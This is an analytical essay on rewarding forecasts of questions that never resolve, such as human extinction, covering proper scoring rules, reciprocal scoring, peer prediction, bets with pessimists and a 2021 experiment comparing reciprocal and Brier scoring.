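# Reciprocal scoring, Bayesian truth serum and other ways to reward forecasts of questions that never resolve

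## Why extinction questions cannot be scored in the ordinary way

In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities for events, and the organizers pay or rank them by how close they came once the outcomes are known. Over a few hundred questions, this separates good forecasters from bad ones, and the people with the best records on short-run questions are now called "superforecasters". The method needs a ground truth, a real outcome or fact against which someone can check the forecast, and some questions have none available. Whether humanity will die out this century is the extreme case, but nobody can check a forecast of what a vetoed law would have done either.

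Economists, statisticians and psychologists have proposed scoring such forecasts against other people's reports instead. Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for how close they come to the median forecast of a separate group. Peer prediction rewards a participant for how well her report predicts another participant's report. Bayesian truth serum rewards answers that are more common than the participants predicted, and the surprisingly popular method uses the same comparison to pick one answer for the group. Other schemes use an aggregate or a later forecast in place of the outcome. It remains unclear whether any of these methods elicit what people know about extinction, or only what they expect others to say.

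### What a proper scoring rule does

Let r be the probability a forecaster reports, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the squared error, (r − y)², which some authors double. Lower scores are better. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Brier was the first, in 1950, to look for a scoring rule that forecasters could not exploit by reporting dishonestly.

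Suppose the forecaster believes the probability is p. Her expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

She has no control over the last term. The term before it is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, so she does best by reporting what she believes. If she believes the probability is 70%, her average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.25 for reporting 90%.

A payment formula with this property is a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call it strictly proper if no other report does as well as the honest one. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. Under the logarithmic score, the forecaster's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happened. Of the two large public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and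 Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

The guarantee applies only to forecasters who want to maximise their expected score, whereas most tournaments reward finishing in the top few places. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated a perfect predictor in a five-question tournament against 30 others. She finished in the top three 13.46% of the time when she reported honestly, 16.2% when she distorted her forecast on one question, and 17.3% when she distorted two. The effect fades as the number of questions grows, so organisers can manage it, and it is less serious than the problems with extinction questions.

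### Outcomes that come too late, or never

At a real interest rate of 3%, a promise of $100 in 75 years is worth about $11 today, and most adults who make the forecast will not live to collect. If the question resolves on the same date whether the answer is "yes" or "no", the delay reduces the present value of every payment by the same proportion. Forecasters then still do best by reporting what they believe, but they have less reason to put effort into the forecast.

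Delay distorts forecasts more when one answer can arrive early and the other cannot. Sempere and Lawsen quote a forecaster in the top 1% on the platform CSET-Foretell discussing whether the US government would file an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook before late January 2025. A "yes" would bring him points soon, but a "no" would probably take years, and he wrote that by then he would not care about his score. Someone with those preferences gains by reporting a higher probability than he believes.

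Other questions can never be resolved. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) give the example of a mask mandate during the COVID-19 pandemic. A government either imposes the mandate or does not, so nobody can observe how many people would have died under the other choice. Asking for a forecast under each condition and scoring the one that applies does not measure the mandate's effect, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when deaths are already rising. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may therefore correctly predict more deaths with the mandate than without it. To isolate the effect, the question has to be about what would happen if the mandate took effect immediately with all else equal, which nobody ever observes. The same problem applies to any question about how much a given policy would reduce the risk of extinction, which is often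 what a funder most wants to know.

### Nobody left to pay

Turn the Brier score into a reward, 1 − (r − y)², and let an organiser promise to pay it in 2100. If humanity survives, the forecaster (or her heirs) collects 1 − r². If it does not, there is nobody to pay and nobody to be paid. Her expected reward is therefore

(1 − p)(1 − r²).

The forecaster's belief p appears only in the factor in front, which her report r cannot change. The rest of the expression is largest at r = 0, so someone who thinks extinction is 1% likely and someone who thinks it is 60% likely would both maximize their expected scores by reporting zero. With an ordinary event, a higher r scores better if the event happens and a lower r scores better if it does not, and these incentives balance at r = p, but with extinction only the incentive to report a lower number remains.

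Changing the scoring formula does not help. Suppose a forecaster who believes the probability of extinction is p reports r, and is paid only if humanity survives. The payment is some function f(r), so its expected value is (1 − p)f(r). The same report maximises this value for every forecaster, whatever their p.

On a $100 prize, an honest report costs a forecaster one cent in expectation if she thinks the probability of extinction is 1%, 90 cents if she thinks it is 10%, and $12.50 if she thinks it is 50%. Over this range, the more likely she thinks extinction is, the stronger her incentive to understate the risk.

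Extinction is the limiting case of a problem that Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2012), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, treat in general: the probabilities that an expert gives depend on her other stakes in the event as well as on the payments. Say a dollar is worth k times as much to her if the event happens as it is if the event does not. Under the Brier reward her best report is then

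r = kp / (kp + 1 − p).

The formula gives p when k = 1 and zero when k = 0. If a catastrophe would halve her chance of living to spend the money, k is ½, and she would report a belief of 10% as about 5%. The antitrust forecaster had a very large k, which pushes the report toward 100%.

After the 2022 extinction tournament, the blog Astral Codex Ten discussed the objection that nobody could receive a prize or credit for correctly predicting extinction. Part of its answer was that most of the prize money rewarded other things, and that at such low probabilities nobody has much to gain by optimising an answer for money or credibility. That seems right, but it is also a reason to doubt that the money improves the forecasts.

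### Small probabilities

Suppose forecasters could be paid in every outcome. A forecaster who believes the risk is 1% but reports 0.1% understates it tenfold, yet her expected penalty rises by only (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081 Brier points, or less than one cent on a $100 prize.

Waiting for the outcome would not help much either. In the 2022 tournament, the typical superforecaster gave about a 0.4% chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100, and the typical domain expert gave 3%. The first forecast makes survival 99.6% likely and the second makes it 97% likely, so survival to 2100 would shift the odds between the two forecasts by less than 3%.

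The logarithmic score is much more sensitive here. Its units differ from Brier points, so a fair comparison divides each expected loss by what the same forecaster would lose by answering 50%. By that measure, the loss from the tenfold understatement is 0.03% under the Brier score and 2.2% under the logarithmic score, about 65 times as much. If she reports zero, her expected loss is 0.0001 under the Brier score and infinite under the logarithmic score. This is why Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a plan for future tournaments, recommend logarithmic rules for the subject. They reject a more radical proposal to punish underestimates of existential risk more heavily than overestimates. They think policymakers should instead weigh the harm from each kind of error after receiving an unbiased forecast.

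The logarithmic score is a real improvement for rare events that leave people alive, though an organiser with a finite budget has to cap the penalty. It changes very little for extinction. If humanity survives, the forecaster who said 0.1% scores 0.009 better than the one who said 1%. She scores 2.3 worse only if humanity dies out, when nobody would be left to apply the penalty.

### Money now, or nearer questions

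One common way around this problem is to pay the pessimist first, so that they can use the money while the world lasts. Caplan (2017) published the terms of such a bet between Bryan Caplan, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan describes a second bet on the same terms, in which he paid Greg Colbourn $250 against a repayment of $500. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a larger bet on survival to the end of 2027, in which Colbourn also took the pessimist's side.

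This does fix the missing payment, but the bet is also a loan, so it is less clear what it reveals about anyone's probability. The borrower repays double after 13 years, which amounts to 5.5% a year in real terms, and owes nothing if the world ends. If he is indifferent between money now and money later, he gains only if he puts the risk above 50%. If he could otherwise borrow at 3%, the threshold drops to about 27%. If his alternative is a credit card, he gains at any probability. When the risk is low, the interest rate matters far more than the probability. Over 75 years, the difference between a 1% risk and a 0.1% risk is equivalent to about a hundredth of a percentage point of annual interest.

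The bets also need two people who disagree enormously. In the €10,000 case, one side put the risk at about one in ten million a year, while the other expected artificial general intelligence within five years and put the chance of doom at roughly 90% if it came. Two experts whose estimates are 1% and 0.1% would gain almost nothing by betting with each other. The side owed money may also struggle to collect it from someone who did not expect to be alive to repay it. Long bets also tie up capital. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, an essay on wagers made for charity, notes that the longer a bet runs, the worse it does compared with saving the money and giving it later.

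The other way around the problem is to ask about earlier events that bear on the distant one. In their 2022 plan, Karger and colleagues arrange these questions in trees. One illustrative tree starts with whether an AI system will score above 70% on a programming benchmark by 2030, moves to whether world economic growth will exceed 15% a year by 2045, and ends with whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The early questions resolve soon enough to score in the ordinary way.

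The last branch does not resolve, and the extinction forecast depends heavily on it. A forecaster can be right about the benchmark and about growth and still have no idea how likely catastrophe is given both. The plan would grade a question by how much later forecasts differ between its two possible answers, relative to how much forecasters disagree within each branch. But that grade also depends on forecasts, so a question would score well if forecasters widely shared a mistaken belief about what its answer leads to. Informative events also tend to be rare. Forecasters would learn a great deal about the danger of nuclear extinction from a nuclear attack on Tokyo, but one will almost certainly not happen in the next few years. A naval skirmish with a few deaths is far more likely but would barely change their estimates. Karger and colleagues concede that no one yet knows how fast the link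 between early indicators and long-run outcomes weakens.

### Honesty, effort and accuracy

A scoring scheme can achieve effort, honesty or accuracy without the other two, but discussions of scoring often combine these aims. Gneiting and Raftery say the role of a scoring rule is to encourage both careful assessments and honesty. In their 2021 paper, Karger and colleagues ask how to elicit "high-effort truthful and accurate beliefs" when questions have no checkable answer.

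Honesty means that the report matches the belief, however lazy or mistaken the belief. This is what propriety secures.

A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for doing research. Under the Brier score, the expected gain from research equals the expected squared change in the forecaster's probability. If research will move her from 50% to either 80% or 20% with equal chances, it is worth $9 on a $100 prize. Suppose instead that she starts at 1%, and research has a one in five chance of moving her to 4% and will otherwise move her to 0.25%. Her estimate will change by a factor of four either way, but the research is worth only about two cents. For questions in this range, even a proper score that is paid in full gives forecasters almost no incentive to do research.

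Accuracy depends on whether a forecast matches the world, so no payment can guarantee it. Honest, hard-working forecasters who all rely on the same bad model will all be wrong. Ordinary tournaments eventually expose such errors by comparing forecasts with outcomes. A scheme that compares forecasts with other forecasts has no such built-in check, so getting forecasters to report honestly does not by itself show that their forecasts are correct.

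### The example panel

We can compare the schemes on the same numbers by using an invented panel of many experts. Each expert privately judges whether the risk of human extinction this century is above or below 1%. That judgment is her signal, the private evidence or impression on which her honest answer rests.

There are two possible worlds, and nobody observes which one is real. In the high-risk world, "above" is the right answer on the evidence, and half the panel gives it. In the low-risk world, "below" is right, and only a tenth of the panel says "above". Before forming a judgment, every expert gives the high-risk world a probability of 20%. This is the common prior, the assumption that participants began with the same beliefs and differ only in their signals. The assumption is strong, and real experts on extinction plainly do not satisfy it.

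An expert who finds herself judging "above" has learned something about her colleagues. Overall, the chance of an "above" judgment is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18, and 0.10 of that comes from the high-risk world. So she now gives that world a probability of 0.10 / 0.18, or about 56%, and expects a share of

0.556 × 0.5 + 0.444 × 0.1 = 0.32

of her peers to agree with her. An expert who judges "below" gives the high-risk world 0.10 / 0.82, or about 12%, and expects 0.122 × 0.5 + 0.878 × 0.1 = 0.15 of her peers to say "above".

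| Expert's own judgment | Probability she gives the high-risk world | Share of peers she expects to say "above" |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | 56% | 32% |
| Below 1% | 12% | 15% |

An ordinary score compares each expert's forecast with the outcome, so her colleagues' reports do not affect her score. If she is scored against her colleagues' reports instead, her best report depends on theirs, and the analysis needs the idea of an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies from which no participant gains by departing alone. In a truthful equilibrium, everyone reports honestly. In an uninformative equilibrium, the reports do not depend on anyone's signal, for example because everyone gives the same stock answer.

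Suppose the organiser pays each expert a dollar for matching a randomly chosen colleague. If everyone else says "below" regardless of what they think, an expert is certain to earn the dollar by saying "below" too, so everyone saying "below" is an uninformative equilibrium. Everyone answering honestly is not an equilibrium, because an expert who judges "above" expects 68% of her honest colleagues to say "below" and would do better to join them. But the two kinds of expert expect different proportions of the panel to judge "above": 32% for those who judge "above" themselves and 15% for those who judge "below". Without an outcome to check answers against, a scoring scheme can use only that difference to tell them apart.

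## How reciprocal scoring works

Reciprocal scoring judges each forecaster against the median forecast of a separate group instead of the actual outcome. That median is available as soon as the tournament closes, so the organiser can pay everyone within days, even if the question never resolves. Because forecasters earn most by predicting what the other group will say, the scheme works only if that group is itself trying to get the answer right.

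### The procedure

In the method Karger and colleagues describe in their 2021 paper, an organiser recruits forecasters with strong track records and divides them into two teams that have no contact with each other. Each forecaster predicts the median of the other team's forecasts. Once everyone has submitted, the organiser calculates both medians and pays each forecaster more the closer her forecast is to the other team's median, measured by squared distance. Karger and colleagues prefer the median to the average because a few extreme forecasts barely move it.

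In a two-week reciprocal scoring tournament in the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen people forecast the effects of COVID-19 policies. The forecasters worked alone for the first four days, then could use message boards and see their own team's median. The prize was a linear function of the average squared distance.

Let M be the other team's median, which a forecaster does not know when she reports r. Her expected penalty is

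expected (r − M)² = (r − expected M)² + variance of M.

She cannot affect the variance, so she does best by reporting the value she expects M to have. The algebra is the same as for the Brier score, with M in place of the outcome. She therefore reports her own belief only if she expects the other team's forecast, on average, to match it.

That condition fails on the example panel. If we ask each expert for the probability that the risk is above 1%, the honest answers are 56% from those who judge "above" and 12% from those who judge "below". Now suppose we pay them for coming close to the other team's average, which is easier to work with here than the median because exactly half the panel judges "above" in the high-risk world. If her colleagues are honest, an "above" expert expects 32% of them to report 56% and the rest to report 12%, so her best report is the average, 26%. A "below" expert's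 best report is 19%. If they all expect each other to adjust in this way, their best reports become 21% and 20%, and further rounds bring both to 20%, the common prior, so that no expert's report depends on her signal.

Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, prove a general version of this for output agreement, which pays two people when their answers match or are close. It elicits what both of them know and know that the other knows, but not their private evidence. They also show that, without restrictions on how information is spread among the participants, no scheme without a ground truth can do much better. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, classes reciprocal scoring as output agreement in groups. He thinks a group median gives people more reason to use private evidence than a single partner's answer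 does, since the median may be closer to the truth than any one member's answer. That is plausible, but the panel shows that this added incentive may not be enough.

### Anna, Bob and Charlie

Karger and colleagues still expect honest answers, and they use an example to explain why. Three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 with almost no effort, 100 million after a quick Google search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They cannot see one another's answers. They win a large prize if all three give the same number, and nothing otherwise.

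This game has three equilibria, one for each number. If Bob and Charlie say 0, Anna wins by saying 0 and loses by saying anything else, no matter how good her reasons are. The organiser cannot disqualify the bad answers, because he does not know that 500 million is the best one.

Two further assumptions rule out every answer except 500 million. First, Anna always does the modelling and reports what she finds, and Bob and Charlie know the group includes at least one such person, though they need not know who it is. Second, everyone believes serious modelling would lead anyone to the same number. An answer of 0 or 100 million is then certain to differ from Anna's and win nothing, so Bob and Charlie have to do the modelling too. The authors say the argument holds for a group of any size, even a million people.

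The example works only because the prize requires unanimity, which gives Anna a veto. Under the real procedure, forecasters are paid according to how close they are to the other team's median. Suppose each team of twelve has one Anna, who answers 500 million, and eleven people who answer 0. Both medians are 0, so the eleven collect the full prize and Anna earns the least. She would need six allies on her own team to raise its median to 500 million. If the target were the average, one Anna on each team would be enough, because the others would gain by moving their answers toward hers until everyone reported 500 million. The median limits the influence of outliers, including a lone hard worker. Forecasters therefore have to believe that most of the other team is working hard, which is a much stronger belief than the example requires.

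That belief may well be reasonable for superforecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a commentary on the paper, points out that they are good at forecasting, know that the others are good at it, and know that the others know this.

The assumption that forecasters who work hard will reach similar answers is harder to defend. Karger and colleagues call it a common prior, although that term normally refers to what people believe before their research, not after it. Careful forecasters disagree about the risk of extinction from AI. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put it at 0.4% and domain experts at 3%. Suppose Bob's research leads him to 3%, and he thinks Anna is equally likely to have reached either figure. If the prize requires an exact match, he has to guess what kind of forecaster Anna is, and an hour spent studying her temperament may improve his chances more than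 an hour spent studying AI. If he is scored on the squared distance between their answers, his best answer is 1.7%, the average of the two figures, which neither of them believes.

Karger and colleagues discuss a variant for disputes with recognisable camps, which was devised for arguments about China. The organisers identify the main schools of thought and reward forecasters for predicting what each would say. This makes the disagreement visible and may help less experienced forecasters organise the problem. But it rewards forecasters for understanding the camps, and someone still has to decide which camp is right.

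### Four departures from honesty

The paper acknowledges that the scheme is not "knave-proof". It lists four reasons why a forecaster might report something other than her belief, and proposes a safeguard for each.

A forecaster may expect the other team to be biased. If she thinks its members are too optimistic about pandemics, her best strategy is to make equally optimistic forecasts. The safeguard is to recruit people with such good records that predicting they will be biased would lower her score. In their 2022 plan for existential-risk tournaments, Karger and colleagues add that each team must believe the other cares most about preserving that record. But superforecasters earned their records on short-run questions, which tell us little about whether their forecasts of extinction are biased in one direction. Anyone who has seen the 2022 results can also roughly predict their median.

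She may have private information. Lehmann gives the example of a player who has to label a picture of a lynx and recognises it as an Iberian lynx. She writes "lynx", because her partner probably will not know the species. Karger and colleagues imagine a forecaster who has read a relevant article in an uncommon language, and their safeguard is a large team whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of discovering the article, the chance that all of them miss it is

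0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005, or about 0.5%.

The forecaster can therefore be almost sure that somebody on the other team has found the article. But she is trying to predict that team's median, and on these numbers she should expect only five of its fifty members to have found it. If those five raise their own forecasts without telling anyone, the median moves up by two or three places in the ranking of fifty forecasts. For it to move further, they have to share the article with their colleagues and persuade them.

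Suppose a forecaster finds an article that would raise an informed forecast from 1% to 3%. If she is 99.5% sure that it has moved the other team's median to 3%, she should report 2.99%. If she puts the chance at 30%, she should report 1.6%, which leaves out most of what she learned. The assumption of independence also matters, because fifty people who all search in English will tend to miss the same article. For extinction questions, the private evidence is often an expert's intuition about a technical field, which a colleague cannot look up.

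A forecaster may be lazy. To discourage this, the authors suggest recruiting people who value their reputation among teammates, requiring regular contributions to the team's discussion, and holding a separate competition for the best written reasoning, with outside judges. These measures are sensible, but none is part of the scoring formula. They also don't show whether two teams worked independently or relied on the same source. When Astral Codex Ten checked the COVID forecasts against what it considered the best paper on the subject, it noted that forecasters could have matched the paper's findings by reading and repeating them.

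Finally, a forecaster may collude with a friend on the opposite team by agreeing on a number and skipping the research. The proposed safeguards are to keep team membership anonymous, monitor the discussions, and use more than two teams, so that a forecaster might be scored against the aggregate of several teams or a randomly chosen member of one. These measures would make an explicit deal harder to arrange, but they would not stop people from settling on an obvious round number, such as 1%, without communicating.

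After the COVID tournament, 19 participants completed an anonymous survey about whether they had done any of this. Twelve said they had always reported their exact beliefs and seven said they sometimes had not. Those seven put the average difference between belief and report at 15%. Four forecasters cited expected bias in the other group, three cited private information, and five thought they could spot patterns in how people would respond. The most common reason, given by seven, was that they had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was objectively inaccurate. That reason is not on the list of four.

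The platform showed them that median. Keeping the teams apart stops forecasters from copying the target directly, but they can still see the best available predictor of it. An organiser could hide the team medians, but forecasters would soon get a rough idea of them through free discussion within the team, which is the safeguard against withheld information.

### Truth, agreement and effort

Karger and colleagues also offer a formal model, adapted from work by Myatt and Wallace on games in which people want to coordinate. Let θ be the best possible forecast, which nobody knows. A forecaster chooses an amount of effort e, and her research gives her an estimate θᵢ that is right on average and has variance 1/e, so doubling her effort halves the variance. She then reports f. Her utility is

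U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e),

where f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts, which stands in for the median. The number α measures how much she cares about the truth for its own sake, π is the prize for agreement, and C(e) is the cost of her effort.

In the form that the 2022 plan gives, her best report is a weighted average:

f = α/(α + π) × (her expectation of θ) + π/(α + π) × (her expectation of f̄).

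If the other forecasters report what they found, their errors cancel in a large group, so f̄ equals θ. Forecaster i's best guess at θ is her own finding, θᵢ, so both expectations equal θᵢ and she reports θᵢ. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium.

The model also shows how a prize could increase effort. An honest forecaster misses both the truth and the average by the size of her own error, so her expected loss is (α + π)/e. A larger prize increases the loss from the same error. If each unit of effort is equally burdensome, quadrupling α + π doubles her effort. The organiser can't reward effort without the prize for agreement, because he never observes θ.

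This result depends on α being above zero. If forecasters cared only about the prize, they could all add 100 million deaths to their findings and none would gain by stopping. Any concern for the truth works against such a shared bias, but the effect can be weak. A forecaster who weights agreement ten times as heavily as truth will pass on 10/11 of whatever bias she expects in the others.

The model's most important assumption, given in a footnote, is that every forecaster starts with a flat prior, under which all values of θ are equally likely. Before doing her own research, a forecaster has no idea whether pandemics will kill a thousand people or a billion, and she shares no prior information with her colleagues. Her own finding is then her best guide both to the truth and to what the others will say. Real forecasters have read many of the same books and published estimates, and when they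 share a starting point, their reports lean toward it, as the panel's did. The model also assumes that forecasters' errors are independent, so it leaves out the case in which they all rely on the same bad argument.

### The 2022 plan for existential risk

Karger and colleagues propose several uses of reciprocal scoring in existential-risk tournaments. In the simplest, which they call shadowing, the organisers pair each question that will not resolve for years with a question about the other team's median answer. A forecaster might give her own probability of an engineered pandemic within 25 years, and then predict the other team's median for the same event. She would find out within days how accurate her prediction of the median was. Karger and colleagues expect participants to complain that they are being asked the same question twice.

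Shadowing improves on the 2021 design in one respect. A forecaster who thinks her colleagues are wrong can give her own probability in one answer and predict theirs in the other, instead of having to choose between the two. But she is rewarded promptly only for the prediction. Her own probability still can't be scored for decades, and on questions about extinction it can never be usefully scored.

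The plan extends the idea to things that have no outcome. One team designs a question tree of the kind described earlier, and an independent team of accurate forecasters predicts the forecasts at each branch. Teams also try to write explanations that improve each other's forecasts. If an explanation moves a reader from 40% to 60% and the event happens, her squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.16, so the explanation scores 0.20. If the event doesn't happen, it scores −0.20.

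To evaluate a policy, each team estimates how much it would reduce the risk if a government adopted it immediately, and predicts the other team's estimate. Policies would then be compared by the absolute reduction in risk per dollar. Halving a threat of 1 in 1,000 is worth a hundred times as much as halving one of 1 in 100,000.

These uses differ a good deal in how much they rely on agreement. The score for explanations depends on real events, so a persuasive but misleading argument eventually scores poorly. Policy estimates aren't checked against real events, and the authors concede that agreement between teams is "no guarantee of truth" because both may share a misconception.

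This is why they call intersubjective accuracy, a person's skill at predicting other people's forecasts, a silver standard, and accuracy about events the gold standard. They would trust the silver measure only if it reduced random scatter or systematic bias in the forecasts, or helped predict events that do resolve. Organisers can check the last of these on questions that resolve within a few years, but to rely on the measure for extinction, they have to assume that the relationship between the two kinds of accuracy holds over much longer periods.

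The authors are optimistic because people may think more carefully when they will be scored next week than when the answer is 20 years away. In their illustration, accuracy after t years is short-run accuracy multiplied by 0.75 to the power √t under ordinary scoring, and by 0.9 to the power √t with quick feedback from peers. After 25 years, 24% of the initial accuracy would remain under ordinary scoring and 59% with quick feedback. The authors say both rates are guesses. The quick feedback also tells a forecaster how well she understood her peers, so she may mostly learn to predict them.

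### When the target is near 1%

Squared distance worked tolerably for COVID deaths, where forecasts differed by tens of thousands, but it works badly for small probabilities. Suppose the organiser pays $100 × (1 − squared distance) and the other team's median is 1%. A team loses only 81 cents by reporting 10% instead of 1%, and less than a cent by reporting 0.1%. The alternative in the table measures distance in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). In log-odds, 0.1% is −6.9, 1% is −4.6 and 10% is −2.2, so tenfold changes in a small probability are steps of about the same size.

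| Report | Loss on the $100 prize | Squared distance in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.98 cents | 21.3 |
| 0.1% | 0.81 cents | 5.3 |
| 0.5% | 0.25 cents | 0.5 |
| 2% | 1 cent | 0.5 |
| 10% | 81 cents | 5.7 |

A forecaster loses a hundred times as much for a report ten times too high as for one ten times too low, and reporting zero costs her one cent. So, as with the Brier score, she has almost no reason to find out whether her colleagues will say 1% or 0.1%. The 2022 plan favours logarithmic rules for outcomes, but its appendix describes the reciprocal prize in terms of squared distance.

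Changing the scale also changes the best answer. Suppose a forecaster thinks the other team's median is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. Under ordinary squared distance, she should report the average of the two, about 5%. On the log-odds scale, she should report the average of their log-odds, which is equivalent to about 1%. Her beliefs are the same in both cases, but a reader who takes her answer as her estimate of the risk will get a figure five times higher or lower depending on which scale the organiser chose.

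The log-odds scale does make research on small probabilities worth paying for, but a report of zero is infinitely far from every other report, so the organiser has to set a floor, perhaps one in a million. Without a fairly high floor, the difference between one in a million and one in ten million would count for about as much as the difference between 0.1% and 1%, and forecasters would have good reason to spend their time guessing how small a number their colleagues will report. The organiser also has to decide how many dollars a unit of distance is worth.

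## Tests of reciprocal scoring where the truth could be checked

Reciprocal scoring is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check, but researchers can test the accuracy of its forecasts on questions that resolve within weeks. They have done so with film revenues, vaccinations, share prices and the weather, and to a limited extent with deaths from COVID-19. The results are encouraging for ordinary short-run questions. But none of these tests both scored two groups only against each other and had enough outcomes to judge the accuracy of each group.

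### Guessing the guesses at the box office

*Two information aggregation mechanisms for predicting the opening weekend box office revenues* (Court, Gillen and colleagues, 2018) reports field tests in Australia of two ways to collect people's intuitions about how much new films would earn. One works like betting at a racetrack, where those who back the right result share the pool. Except for very small films, the probabilities it produced were indistinguishable from actual revenues. The other asks participants to guess one another's guesses, which suits cases where an organiser cannot reward accuracy. Its forecasts also performed well against the data.

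According to the 2015 working paper of the same title, the participants were film school students. They therefore knew the subject and could expect the others to know it too. Karger and colleagues point out that the study was small, with 167 participants, and had no control group. The students might have done just as well if simply asked for their best guess. The study therefore suggests that guesses about other people's guesses can stay close to the truth, but not that the payment scheme was the reason.

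### The 2021 experiment

Karger and colleagues' Study 1 had a control group. In early June 2021 they recruited 1,479 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and asked them ten questions about 30 June. Five were about COVID-19 cases, deaths and vaccinations in New York, the United States and India. The other five were about the oil price, the S&P 500 share index, the temperature in New York and Sydney, and the number of earthquakes worldwide. For each quantity, participants gave five numbers, ranging from one they thought had a 5% chance of being too high to one they thought had a 95% chance. The researchers had registered their analysis in advance. They excluded 195 people who failed attention or comprehension checks, finished in under 15 minutes or gave logically impossible answers, which left 1,284.

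They assigned these people at random to three groups. In the Brier group, the five participants whose forecasts came closest to the outcomes would each win $100. In the reciprocal group, the same prizes would go to the five whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters. The superforecasters answered the same questions and could win prizes for accuracy against the outcomes. The control group had a lottery for five payments of $100 instead of accuracy prizes.

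The main measure was the squared error of each participant's middle forecast. Errors in degrees and errors in vaccinations are not comparable, so the researchers rescaled the errors on each question by the control group's average and spread, and averaged them across questions. A score of zero means the control group's average error, and lower is better. The control group's median score is below zero because some very bad forecasts raised its average error.

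| Group | Participants | Median error, middle forecast | Average error, middle forecast | Median error, all five numbers | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | 0.00 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Brier | 423 | −0.53 | −0.18 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal | 428 | −0.52 | −0.12 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.83 | −0.82 | 135 |

On the main measure, the reciprocal and Brier groups had almost the same median error, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.40). The reciprocal group did better than the control group (p = 0.001). It also put in about as much effort as the Brier group, judged by time spent and number of sources consulted. A pilot almost a year earlier, with different participants and questions, also showed no significant difference between the two schemes, though the authors say it was too small to detect much.

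This result supports reciprocal scoring. When the researchers scored forecasts against other people's opinions instead of the outcome, the typical participant still worked on the questions and forecast about as well.

The comparison with the control group is harder to interpret, because the groups differed in more than their prizes. The researchers asked control participants to answer as if they were talking with friends. Participants in the other two groups read about superforecasters and learned that the winners could become superforecasters themselves. Some of their advantage may have come from being asked to take accuracy seriously, regardless of the scoring rule. But the researchers also told the control group, on a later screen of the instructions, that its "most successful" participants would receive the $100, which may have made the groups more alike than intended.

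### How close the two groups were

The p-value of 0.40 doesn't establish Karger and colleagues' conclusion that the reciprocal group was as accurate as the Brier group. Chance could easily have produced a gap this large if the two schemes were equally good, but the test could also have missed a real difference.

The reciprocal group's average error was 0.06 worse than the Brier group's. Given the spread of scores within each group, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.07 better to 0.19 worse. The Brier group's advantage over the control group was 0.18, so judging by the averages, reciprocal scoring may have been slightly better than scoring against outcomes, or it may have lost the entire benefit. The medians look more favourable to reciprocal scoring, partly because a few very bad forecasts barely affect them. To show that the schemes were equivalent, the researchers would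 have had to decide in advance how large a loss mattered and then collect enough data to rule it out.

The Brier group did significantly better than the control group on only four of the ten questions: deaths in India, the share index, the temperature in New York and earthquakes. On the other six, paying for accuracy had no detectable benefit, so we learn very little from finding no difference between two ways of paying for it.

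The researchers also compared the groups on all five numbers that participants gave for each question. On this measure, the reciprocal group did worse than the Brier group, with a median error of −0.51 against −0.61 (p = 0.03). Its gain over the control group was about two-thirds as large as the Brier group's.

That looks like evidence of a modest cost, but the measure has a flaw. It adds up the squared distances between each of the five numbers and the outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees for New York, and the temperature turns out to be 75. Her error is

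225 + 25 + 25 + 225 + 625 = 1,125.

If she had answered 80 five times, claiming a certainty she did not have, her error would have been 125. Under this formula, a forecaster always expects a worse score if she admits uncertainty. The reciprocal group's typical range was wider than the Brier group's on eight of the ten questions and equally wide on the other two, so it would have scored worse even if the extra width was justified. The significant result may therefore reflect wider ranges rather than worse knowledge. If the researchers awarded the Brier group's prizes by the same formula, that group was not rewarded under a proper scoring rule either.

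### A panel with its own link to the outcome

The reciprocal group predicted the forecasts of the superforecaster panel, whose members were competing to be accurate about real events, not to predict the reciprocal group. Lehmann therefore thinks the experiment is much closer to proxy scoring, in which a good estimate stands in for the outcome, than to reciprocal scoring.

This matters because the superforecasters had a reason to be accurate that did not depend on anyone else's forecast. If they aim at the truth, people trying to match them should too. Two panels forecasting extinction have no such link to the outcome. Each can adjust to what it expects from the other, as the experts in the example panel did until they all reported 20% regardless of their private evidence. That could not have happened in Study 1, because the superforecasters had no reason to adjust to the participants.

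The instructions described this arrangement inaccurately. Participants read that superforecasters would be scored on how well they matched one another, whereas the paper's main text describes prizes for accuracy against outcomes. But the same screen called superforecasters very accurate and advised participants that the best way to win was by "being as accurate as possible", which was much the same advice as the Brier group received.

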